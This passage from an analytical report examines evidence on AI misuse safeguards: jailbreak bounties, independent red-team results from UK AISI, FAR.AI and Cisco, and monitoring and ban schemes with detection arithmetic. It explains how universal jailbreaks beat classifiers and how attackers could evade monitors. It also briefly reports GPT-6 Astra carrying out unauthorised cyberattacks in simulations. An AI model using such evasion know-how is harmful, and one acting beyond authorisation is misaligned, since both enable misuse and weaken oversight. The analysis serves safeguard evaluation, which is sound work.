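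Pooling the newer designs strengthens the evidence of improvement. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in the newer designs' favour would occur less than 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Anthropic would need roughly 2.5 million queries against each of two systems to have an 80% chance of confirming a halved rate at the usual standard of significance, and its four campaigns totalled about 1.7 million.

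Even these calculations overstate what the data can show. A few skilled people probably made most of the findings, and someone who has found one attack can often adapt it into another, so the findings are not independent. Conditions also changed between campaigns. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. The classifiers also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

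The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort, because a thousand near-identical prompts test a classifier less than ten new ideas do. Participants sent the production system about 114 queries per estimated hour, or about one every half minute, which suggests that some of them used software to send variations of the same attempt.

Time to discovery is also a poor guide. Cunningham and colleagues note that the production system took the longest to yield a first vulnerability, at 30 hours. But that was its only finding, so 30 hours is also its average, which is slightly shorter than the cascade's average of 33. The fastest of several findings will usually be quicker than a lone finding, so a system that fewer people attack tends to look better on this measure. The team prefers the rate per query for that reason.

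### Experts outside the bounty

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. This is the most important result on expert attackers. The paper omits the number of jailbreaks, the hours spent and the experts' names. Cunningham and colleagues thank two government institutes and a non-profit laboratory for testing various versions of the system, but don't link any of them to the jailbreaks.

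A classifier can therefore pass a bounty and still have universal jailbreaks. The cascade had withstood 569,000 queries from people competing for up to $35,000, which was more testing than either the exchange classifier or the production system received, but universal jailbreaks for it existed all along. The bounty measured what its participants could find for the money on offer, and a better-equipped team could find more.

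The bounty result does not establish that the production system is stronger than the cascade, though it may be. At the cascade's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 findings on average, and one or none about half the time. A system no stronger than the cascade could therefore easily have produced the single finding. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable attempt by outside experts on the production system, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for it applies only to the bounty.

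Classifiers could still be useful despite the footnote. If finding a universal jailbreak takes that much work, most would-be attackers would have to get one from an expert, and the protection would depend on how many experts share their methods and how quickly Anthropic notices.

### How much capability an attack destroys

Attacks that get past a classifier may also make the model's answers much less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had worked on the old design. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 49%, and the other cut it to 32.3%.

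Raw scores understate the loss because GPQA questions offer four possible answers, so guessing alone would score 25%. Without an attack, the model scored 49.2 points above guessing. One attack left it 24 points above, about half of its original advantage, and the other left it 7.3 points above, about 15%. A person using the more damaging attack would get mostly wrong answers, and a novice would have no good way to tell which ones were right.

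Developers can't treat this loss as another layer of defence, because not every successful attack does that much damage. Both attacks used the same broad type of disguise, but one kept more than three times as much of the model's advantage as the other. Two measurements can't establish a minimum loss, and multiple-choice science questions are only a stand-in for the practical guidance that a weapon maker would want.

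The variation also affects the bounty counts, because an answer passes with half of the unguarded score. An attack that barely passes on six questions counts as much as one that yields nearly complete answers to all eight. In the prototype test, participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed. Anthropic later raised the payment by 5% for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. It also moved reward money towards attacks that answered more questions, but its main measure still doesn't reflect quality above the pass mark.

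### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests but has published much less about them. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several different prompts. Later that year, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* offered the same prizes for OpenAI's next model.

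OpenAI counts an attack as successful only if a single prompt works from a new chat, while Anthropic accepts a general method that the attacker adapts to each question. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the number of questions to five. Under its terms, a prompt that produces the answers but triggers moderation does not qualify, since an account ban could stop a real attacker.

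In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The announcement does not mention any winners from earlier rounds, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had won and it wanted more effort, or because people had won and it wanted to hear about further weaknesses before someone else used them. Without the number of participants, the hours they spent and the outcomes, outsiders cannot use the contests to estimate how strong OpenAI's classifiers are.

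OpenAI has disclosed more about its automated testing. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, that would cost 14 times the top bounty prize. The search at least partly succeeded, since *Path to Astra* reports that intensive automated red teaming had found universal jailbreaks and that OpenAI improved its safeguards' coverage of them. It doesn't give the number found or the number, if any, that remain.

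The best-known figures from OpenAI's tests of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, measure refusal training rather than classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it ran its main jailbreak tests without the classifiers and designed its fixed set of attack prompts to beat earlier models. Some of Astra's lead on that set therefore comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Astra also did better against automated attackers that adapted over several turns. In that test, OpenAI counted a defence as successful only if the model withstood every attempt, which reflects the threat from a persistent attacker better than an average refusal rate does.

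### Bounties for cybersecurity

Anthropic opened a bounty on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks when it redeployed Fable 5 in 2026. Its announcement describes how it might grade the reports and gives no results. Counting answers to a fixed set of questions works poorly in this field, since one serious software flaw can matter more than many routine ones. Anthropic therefore proposes to score each jailbreak on four scales and add up the results, for an overall severity from 0 to 4:

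- how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks the technique works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The rating depends partly on the date. Anthropic cites Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before other tools could, would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A drop in severe reports could therefore mean that Anthropic's classifiers had improved, or only that other tools could now find the same flaws as its model.

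The scale that rates how easily attackers could obtain a jailbreak also makes it harder to judge the classifiers by their bounty. A jailbreak scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. That makes sense for estimating the immediate danger, since few attackers could use such a jailbreak. But people who report to a bounty usually keep their findings secret, so their reports will tend to receive lower ratings than the same jailbreaks would if they leaked. An expert attacker who found one independently would still get everything it unlocks, whatever rating the report received.

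## What have independent testers found?

Independent testers choose their own questions and can run the same test on several companies' products. Three teams' published results seem to contradict one another, mostly because the teams made different requests, graded answers differently, put in different kinds of effort and tested different products. In July 2026 the non-profit research group FAR.AI announced that none of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days earlier, a news report had described researchers at the technology company Cisco getting past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The UK AI Security Institute had by then reported breaking every system whose safeguards it had tested.

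### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute attacks safeguards in partnership with the companies that build them. In its December 2025 report, the institute said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, a looser definition than the bounties' fixed pass marks.

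A perfect record of breaking systems shows that no tested safeguard was unbreakable, but it doesn't show how much protection each one gave. The rise in expert effort from 10 minutes to more than seven hours is better evidence of that, but it compares just one successful search on each of two systems. Luck and the choice of attacker could explain part of the 40-fold difference, though probably not most of it. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer to develop a similar attack.

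The improvement was also very uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. Even within one restricted category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Differences between categories, such as the one Davies described between biological misuse and other harmful requests, were about as large as differences between systems. The institute says such gaps arise because developers often build a monitoring model for only one category, and because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block.

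The jailbreaks the institute published in 2026 were mainly for cyberattacks. It tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model works through many steps on its own. Developing the jailbreak took six hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

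The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some of them within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. They did not appear to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill, so attackers would have avoided the large loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured for two other jailbreaks. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones.

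OpenAI says GPT-5.6's safeguards are meant to make malicious use at scale harder. By that standard, a jailbreak that takes an expert several hours to develop and stops working once OpenAI learns of it may be tolerable. But OpenAI can only block attacks it knows about, and a criminal or a state has no reason to report one.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 can't be compared directly with the seven hours of the 2025 test, because the 2025 test covered biological misuse and the GPT-5.5 test covered cyberattacks, where harmful requests look more like ordinary work. Attackers' tools also change. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

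Evidence on the newest models is thinner. No red-team post that the UK AI Security Institute published up to 23 November 2026 has a title indicating a jailbreak test of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Its September post on Astra is about cyberattacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation. OpenAI says internal and external jailbreak testing helped establish that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. This developer's summary can't replace an outside tester's own figures for how long the safeguards lasted.

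The institute's counterpart in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that its voluntary work with the two bodies had included joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse and had led to security improvements. Such cooperation helps a company fix flaws in its safeguards, but it doesn't let anyone compare them with competitors' safeguards.

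### FAR.AI's leaderboard

To make that comparison, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against the leading models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It sent the attacks through the developers' paid services, so any classifiers in use there could act on them.

The team started with 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer then put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The team fixed all the attacks in advance, so nobody could revise one after seeing how the model responded.

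The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages:

1. It tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept the attack for that domain if at least four succeeded.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
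3. It tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of them, or three quarters, counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

The results split the four models into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
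| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The team also found no universal jailbreaks for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Of the random attacks on Grok 4.5, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert did best on the combinations of model and domain where random search had done well. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of known weaknesses but did not find new kinds. A developer could therefore find many of its models' worst weaknesses with a cheap automated search before paying experts.

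F5 (2026), which sells security products, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last in its August 2026 index. This fits the UK institute's finding that some developers' systems are far easier to break than others. The difference between models matters to every developer because an attacker can switch models. Strong classifiers on Fable 5 do little to stop someone who can get equally useful help from Grok 4.5, so they mainly protect against misuse of capabilities that less protected models lack.

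### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages: FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that it spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the work of collecting the techniques and building it. They are most useful for ranking models.

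This kind of average can also be misleading when many of the jailbreaks are near-copies. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate of what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak in a given domain. It allows for near-copies and assumes that the attacker drops weak candidates early. In the four domains where random search found anything, this estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of method can change a figure greatly. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24, while the second method gives $206.

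For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the second method puts the cost of a search at a minimum of $14,200. FAR.AI calculated this from the highest success rate that was still plausible after so many failures, and did not spend that amount on either model. The figure is the same for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biological weapons on Grok 4.5. It therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one defence, and twice as many failed attacks would roughly double it.

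FAR.AI says the cost varies more than a hundredfold between models, but this compares the $58 average with the $14,200 minimum, which were calculated differently. If the method behind the $14,200 figure is used throughout, that minimum is about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok 4.5 and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is still very large, and it could be larger because $14,200 is only a minimum.

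### Biology and the grader

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. The expert-guided attacks also found none on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI was therefore wrong to announce that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

Part of the biology result may come from the grading. To count as a successful attack, an answer had to satisfy three automated graders, which judged whether it complied with the request, addressed it and contained enough of the expected harmful details. Members of the team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks but had missed 23.6% of the successful ones overall and a third of those in biology.

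Those misses matter because an attack had to get harmful answers to 54 of the 72 biology requests to count as universal. If an attack succeeded on all 72 but the graders missed a third of the harmful answers, it would score only 48 on average. The real misses can't be spread so evenly, because the same method found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. The error rate also comes from only 60 successful answers. Still, the test could easily have overlooked some biology jailbreaks that worked most of the time. Stronger defences probably explain much of the result too, since the UK institute also found biology to be among the best-defended categories.

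Grading errors are a less likely explanation for the zeros on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The hand-checked sample included 200 random answers from the same companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the team found no successful jailbreaks among them after reviewing every disagreement. The team also ran its first stage on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which should have made them somewhat easier to break.

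### What zero successes in 1,000 attacks proves

Let p be the share of all attacks, drawn in the same random way, that would be universal jailbreaks for a given model. The chance that one attack fails is 1 − p, so the chance that 1,000 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is:

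(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

FAR.AI's random test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This calculation uses the rule of three: if all n attacks fail, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

The 0.3% limit is well below the 6.3% of attacks that worked on Grok 4.5, so the difference between these models is real. The limit is much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. If one attack in 1,000 worked, a test of this size would still find none about 37% of the time. There are also more than 100 million possible combinations, and 0.3% of them would be about 300,000 working attacks.

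The $14,200 minimum has a similar weakness, since it applies to the average cost of a random search. If 0.3% of attacks worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one that works within their first 100 tries and pay much less than the average.

The same formula gives a limit of about 0.6% for the 500 expert-guided attacks. This limit is only a rough guide, because one person's choices are not a random sample of what experts would try.

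Neither limit applies to attacks outside the pool that FAR.AI drew from. The team started with 67 techniques, so new ones are excluded. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that the attacker revises after each response, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They expect such attacks to be particularly effective against the most robust models. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said that the team deliberately did not build the hardest possible test.

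None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 was a universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyberattacks. The UK institute's experts had earlier taken six hours to develop one that worked on every cyber request. OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests, so the institute's jailbreak may no longer have worked when FAR.AI ran its attacks. But FAR.AI's result is also what one would expect if the safeguards resist well-known techniques but a skilled person who keeps adapting can get past them.

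### Cisco's tests

Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models from five companies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could respond to the model's replies and continue after a refusal.

Attacks on some models succeeded much more often in conversation. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% on Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% on Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off had the highest rate, which rose from 34.2% to 88.3% according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Turning reasoning on cut its rate in conversation by about 45 percentage points, so two customers using what looks like the same product can get very different protection.

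By contrast, the three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversation than against single prompts. An attacker with several turns could always begin with the best single prompt, so extra turns alone should not make attacks fail more often. The two tests therefore probably differed in more than the number of turns. The conversation test also used far fewer cases, about 97 conversations per model.

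Conley and Chang state that they tested the models without the content filters and other controls of a finished product. Their figures therefore reflect refusal training and are almost no evidence about safety classifiers. With single prompts, the models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. If a weapons classifier had been running, it would have let nearly all of those requests through.

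The July 2026 finding is more relevant to classifiers. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline adds that success rates reached 88%. That figure is probably not a success rate for biological weapons queries, because it matches Cisco's May result for Grok 4.1 Fast, which covered all kinds of content, and Grok is not one of the three chatbots in the July report.

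### Why the results conflict

The tests differ in four ways that each affect the result:

| Test | Requests | Attacker | Product | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.5 | Malicious cyber requests, including long tasks | Experts who adapted their attack, about six hours | Model with its safeguards for public use | One method that worked on every request |
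| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Weapons and cyberattacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly public techniques | Models on the developers' paid services | One attack that worked on at least 75% of a domain |
| Cisco, May 2026 | Many kinds of unwanted content | Single prompts, and conversations that adapted | Models without a product's filters | Any one attack that worked |
| Cisco, July 2026 | Information about biological weapons | Researchers, up to five turns | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Getting past the safeguards to obtain such information |

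Different definitions of success could lead to opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks worked on 18 of the 72 requests in a domain. The model would have given 18,000 harmful answers, and a quarter of attempts would have succeeded by Cisco's measure, but there would be no universal jailbreaks by FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's measure suits assessing the risk of a long weapons project, while Cisco's is more relevant when a single answer could do serious harm.

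None of these definitions fully accounts for how useful the answers were. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

This matters most for Cisco's July finding, because "information about biological weapons" can mean anything from the history of a treaty to laboratory instructions. Developers deliberately allow some basic material, as Anthropic does in its rules on chemical weapons. If the chatbots gave Cisco's researchers detailed laboratory guidance with their full weapons safeguards running, the finding would be strong evidence that classifiers fail against modest effort. Textbook material would show only that a patient user can get past a refusal.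 A test that could settle the question would use FAR.AI's technical requests, let experts adapt their attacks as the UK institute does, and have specialists check the answers.

Better test design can't remove differences between attackers as easily, because a tester has to decide how hard to try. FAR.AI's fixed attacks are cheap and repeatable, so they are good for comparing companies. Experts who adapt give a better estimate of what a determined attacker could do, but their results depend on who they are and can't easily be repeated. The UK institute's results therefore deserve more weight than FAR.AI's zeros in judging whether classifiers stop expert attackers. FAR.AI's results are more informative about people who would only copy and combine what others have published.

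Evidence from real attackers doesn't depend on some of these choices. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, of prompts and coding sessions that hackers accidentally left exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models to develop attacks and look for exploitable flaws, and they easily got past the models' safeguards. The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and they can't show how many others gave up after a refusal. The logs are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, even for the same companies' products, because much of a hacker's work consists of dual-use requests, whose answers can serve either legitimate work or an attack. A narrow jailbreak or a plausible excuse may be enough to get those requests answered.

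## Why do some researchers think the problem can be managed soon with known methods?

Researchers who think the problem is manageable mostly accept that experts can break any single classifier. They argue that breakable classifiers can be enough if the developer also watches for suspicious users, bans them and fixes weaknesses quickly. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration could keep trying however often the classifiers stopped them, and the optimistic case depends on preventing real attackers from doing the same.

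### How strong the claims are

Researchers who have published this view do not claim that the problem is easy. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, made a detailed case in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* in January 2024. He wrote that his approach seemed "considerably easier" than making AI models very hard to jailbreak. That is a modest claim, because he also wrote that robustness research had progressed only slowly in ten years. He called the measures "non-trivial" and was unsure whether companies would adopt them by default. One reader summarised his argument more strongly, as "Probably not that complicated" for a careful company.

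In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) apply the word "tractable" only to blocking new jailbreaks soon after they appear, and they describe lasting robustness to jailbreaks as an unsolved challenge. Neither they nor Greenblatt gives a date by which developers will have adequate protection.

Anthropic has come closer to claiming that known methods already work. In its February 2026 risk report, it judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The judgment covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and was based on all the company's safeguards together.

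### The developer's advantages

The restricted categories are narrow. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a developer can check passports, charge higher prices or use human review for those requests, though such measures would be intolerable across a whole service. It can also leave some of the relevant material out of the model's training data, which Anthropic says it has done to some extent.

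The developer also sees every request that reaches its service and can compare one user's requests over weeks, while an attacker sees only the replies. Many high success rates in jailbreak research come from attackers who could keep testing new ideas, and a developer can stop this by closing the account. Attackers can still practice on other models, but they can't be sure a method that works there will work on the developer's service.

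The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that targeted spending has already made attacks harder. None of these advantages applies to open-weight models, which Greenblatt leaves out of his argument.

### Greenblatt's plan

For biology, Greenblatt imagines a small group of people who are not top experts and who would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice to make a weapon. He assumes they would have to send hundreds of queries, or possibly thousands. His plan has five main parts:

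1. The developer removes biology data, especially on virology and the engineering of organisms, from the main model's training. It then checks that the model knows little biology.
2. It offers a separate biology model to users who have proved their identity, for example with a passport. This model might cost five times as much to use, partly to pay for the monitoring.
3. Several different monitoring models score each query and answer for signs of weapons work or attempted jailbreaking. They may have different training and see different parts of the exchange, so a disguise that fools one may not fool the others.
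4. Experts in biology read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the total, and possibly a random sample of the rest.
5. If they find evidence of weapons work, the developer permanently bans the user and tells the FBI. An attempted jailbreak also leads to a permanent ban.

Greenblatt thinks this could work even if each model were as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. Attackers would have to fool the main model and the monitors every time, without learning which attempts had raised suspicion until they were banned. The most important monitoring is silent, because visibly blocking a request shows attackers what doesn't work. Greenblatt would allow some visible blocking, but he considers it a drawback that this gives attackers more chances to experiment.

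To check the plan, he would ask several teams of biologists and jailbreak experts to try to get answers to about 50 varied weapons queries. The teams would know the general design and could build a practice copy from open-weight models. The plan would pass only if the developer was very likely to catch the teams.

Cybercrime needs a different plan, because a developer can't easily remove hacking knowledge from a model that has to write software. Greenblatt reasons that criminals can already hire thousands of hackers, so a model that isn't far better than those hackers does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. He suggests that limiting criminals to 100,000 harmful queries might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, or $1,000 per query. The developer could therefore miss far more queries than in biology, and human reviewers might read only the most suspicious 0.01%. If the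 estimated damage rose too far, the developer could start checking users' identities.

### The arithmetic of repeated detection

Suppose a harmful project needs n queries, and the monitoring catches each one independently with probability p. The attacker escapes only if every query does, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer's chance of catching the attacker is therefore:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

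In Greenblatt's example, human reviewers can read only 0.1% of all queries, the monitoring catches a harmful query 5% of the time, and the project needs 100 queries:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A monitoring system that catches only one in 20 harmful queries would still stop nearly every attacker whose project needs many queries, but it would catch only 40% of attackers who need ten.

The developer must also act before the attacker has finished. If the attacker can send another 20 queries while a suspicious one waits for review, only those among the first 80 can be reviewed in time, and the share of attackers who escape rises from 0.6% to 1.7%. Greenblatt suggests suspending users who have many queries awaiting review.

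A small chance of escape also adds up over many attackers. If 200 people tried independently, about 1.2 would be expected to get through, with a 69.5% chance that at least one did. Greenblatt raises this objection himself and proposes a rule in response. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the developer's models, the developer would have to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more human review.

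The rule would help a great deal if the formula's assumptions held. If the 200 attackers came one at a time, the developer would apply the rule after catching the fourth. The chance that anyone had succeeded by then would be about 2%.

The weakest assumption is independence. An attacker with a universal jailbreak does not face a fresh 5% risk with every query. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that evades every check. The monitoring catches each of the other attackers' queries 5.6% of the time, so that the average is still about 5%. The developer's chance of catching a given attacker is then:

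0.9 × (1 − 0.944¹⁰⁰) ≈ 90%

This figure can't rise above 90%, however many queries the project needs. About 21 of the 200 attackers would get through instead of 1.2. Greenblatt's rule would also be much less effective, because an attacker who evades every check never prompts an investigation. There would be about a 35% chance that someone succeeded before the developer caught its fourth attacker.

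To estimate the risk, the developer therefore needs to know not only the average detection rate but also whether a few attackers account for most of the misses. Using several different monitors is meant to make a shared blind spot less likely. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's cascade, which shows that such blind spots can exist in classifiers that block visibly. Those results don't show whether the experts could have found the jailbreaks against silent monitors if they had been banned each time they were caught.

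The formula applies to harmless users too. If reviewers read 0.1% of harmless queries, a biologist who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one review. A system that automatically banned people after one flag would soon ban most of its heavy users, so a person has to check before any ban. The formula's assumption of independence is unrealistic here too, because the monitors would probably flag the same legitimate virus researchers repeatedly.

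### The cost of human review

Greenblatt first wrote his argument as a reply to a post by Aidan O'Gara, another AI safety researcher. O'Gara liked the plan but objected that it still relied on automated monitors. He argued that monitors less able to resist attack would make the plan cost more or achieve less.

O'Gara first estimated the cost of having people review every query, without automated monitors. Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month sends 300 queries, and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each. Those 75 minutes of work would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. For a service as busy as Google Search, which handles roughly 3 trillion queries a year, review at one cent per query would cost $30 billion. He estimated that this was about two thirds of the search business's annual profit.

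An automated filter that could safely discard 99% of queries would cut these costs by 99%. But O'Gara noted that attacks on detection systems often succeeded in half or even all attempts. He concluded that a filter this unreliable couldn't save much money without letting more misuse through.

Greenblatt replied that the monitors only have to rank queries, not clear them as safe, so that people can read the most suspicious 0.01% to 1%. If one harmful query in 20 reaches that group, the developer will probably catch the attacker before they finish a long project. He also suspected that O'Gara's success rates came from attackers who could keep experimenting. O'Gara confirmed this for the paper he had cited, though he said others had done about as well against models with several defences. He thought Claude 2 could probably meet the requirement of 5% detection with 0.1% false positives. But he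 worried about new kinds of attack and models that accept images, and pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole defence.

Greenblatt's answer deals with most of the cost objection. At a review rate of 0.1%, O'Gara's typical subscriber would have a query reviewed about once every three months. Even if each review took five minutes from an expert paid $100 an hour, the average cost would be $2.50 a month per subscriber. It is less clear that a skilled attacker's queries would reach the reviewers 5% of the time, since the attacker would work hard to make them look ordinary.

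### Bans and identity checks

A banned attacker has to get another account to continue. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure how difficult this is. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer and attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it contains no measurements from real bans.

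They would measure jailbreaking and account replacement separately. One red team tries to get harmful requests answered, and keeps its accounts throughout. Whenever the system would have banned a member, the developer adds time to that person's total. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. In simplified form, the calculation is:

total effort = time spent jailbreaking + (number of bans × time to replace an account)

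Suppose an attacker spends 10 hours finding a jailbreak and loses six accounts in the process. If a new account takes 10 minutes to set up, the bans add only an hour, but if identity checks raise that to 10 hours, the bans add 60 hours. Bans therefore achieve little without identity checks. They also slow attackers less when they arrive with a working jailbreak, because those attackers make fewer mistakes that could get them banned.

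The developer then compares the total effort with the time novices would be willing to spend, and estimates how many would give up. Clymer and colleagues would base these estimates partly on surveys of experts, so the final risk figure would be much less certain than the red team's measurements.

Some evidence suggests that developers can find dangerous users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the radio station WDBO, the cases included unnamed users who tried to get help with research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases don't show how many similar users Anthropic missed, so they don't give a value for p.

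Identity checks also help a developer decide whom to trust. By February 2026, one major life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from Anthropic's classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Users with the right US security clearance could also work without the classifiers in a separate government product. In November 2025, Anthropic began exempting individual employees of large organisations instead of whole organisations, which reduces the number of accounts worth stealing.

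### Keeping conversations for later review

If a developer keeps its users' conversations, it can search them later with models that are too slow or expensive to run during a chat. In May 2025, Anthropic listed these offline classifiers among its safeguards, to identify jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had lowered their priority because the results were not actionable enough.

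That change weakens the link between Greenblatt's argument and Anthropic's practice. His formula describes monitoring that attackers can't see, followed by a ban. Anthropic relies more on classifiers that block an answer immediately, which can prevent harm but also lets attackers learn from each failure. Anthropic may have had good reason to put its effort elsewhere, especially if later review found few real attacks. But a developer that does little such review can't count on the 99.4% in Greenblatt's example.

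Keeping conversations also reduces users' privacy. Greenblatt concedes that privacy concerns might prevent this kind of monitoring on a developer's main service, but he responds that users should not expect their queries to powerful models to be private.

### Rapid response to new attacks

Peng and colleagues tested how well a developer could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing very few examples. They used six known types of attack against OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, with a classifier checking the prompts to each model.

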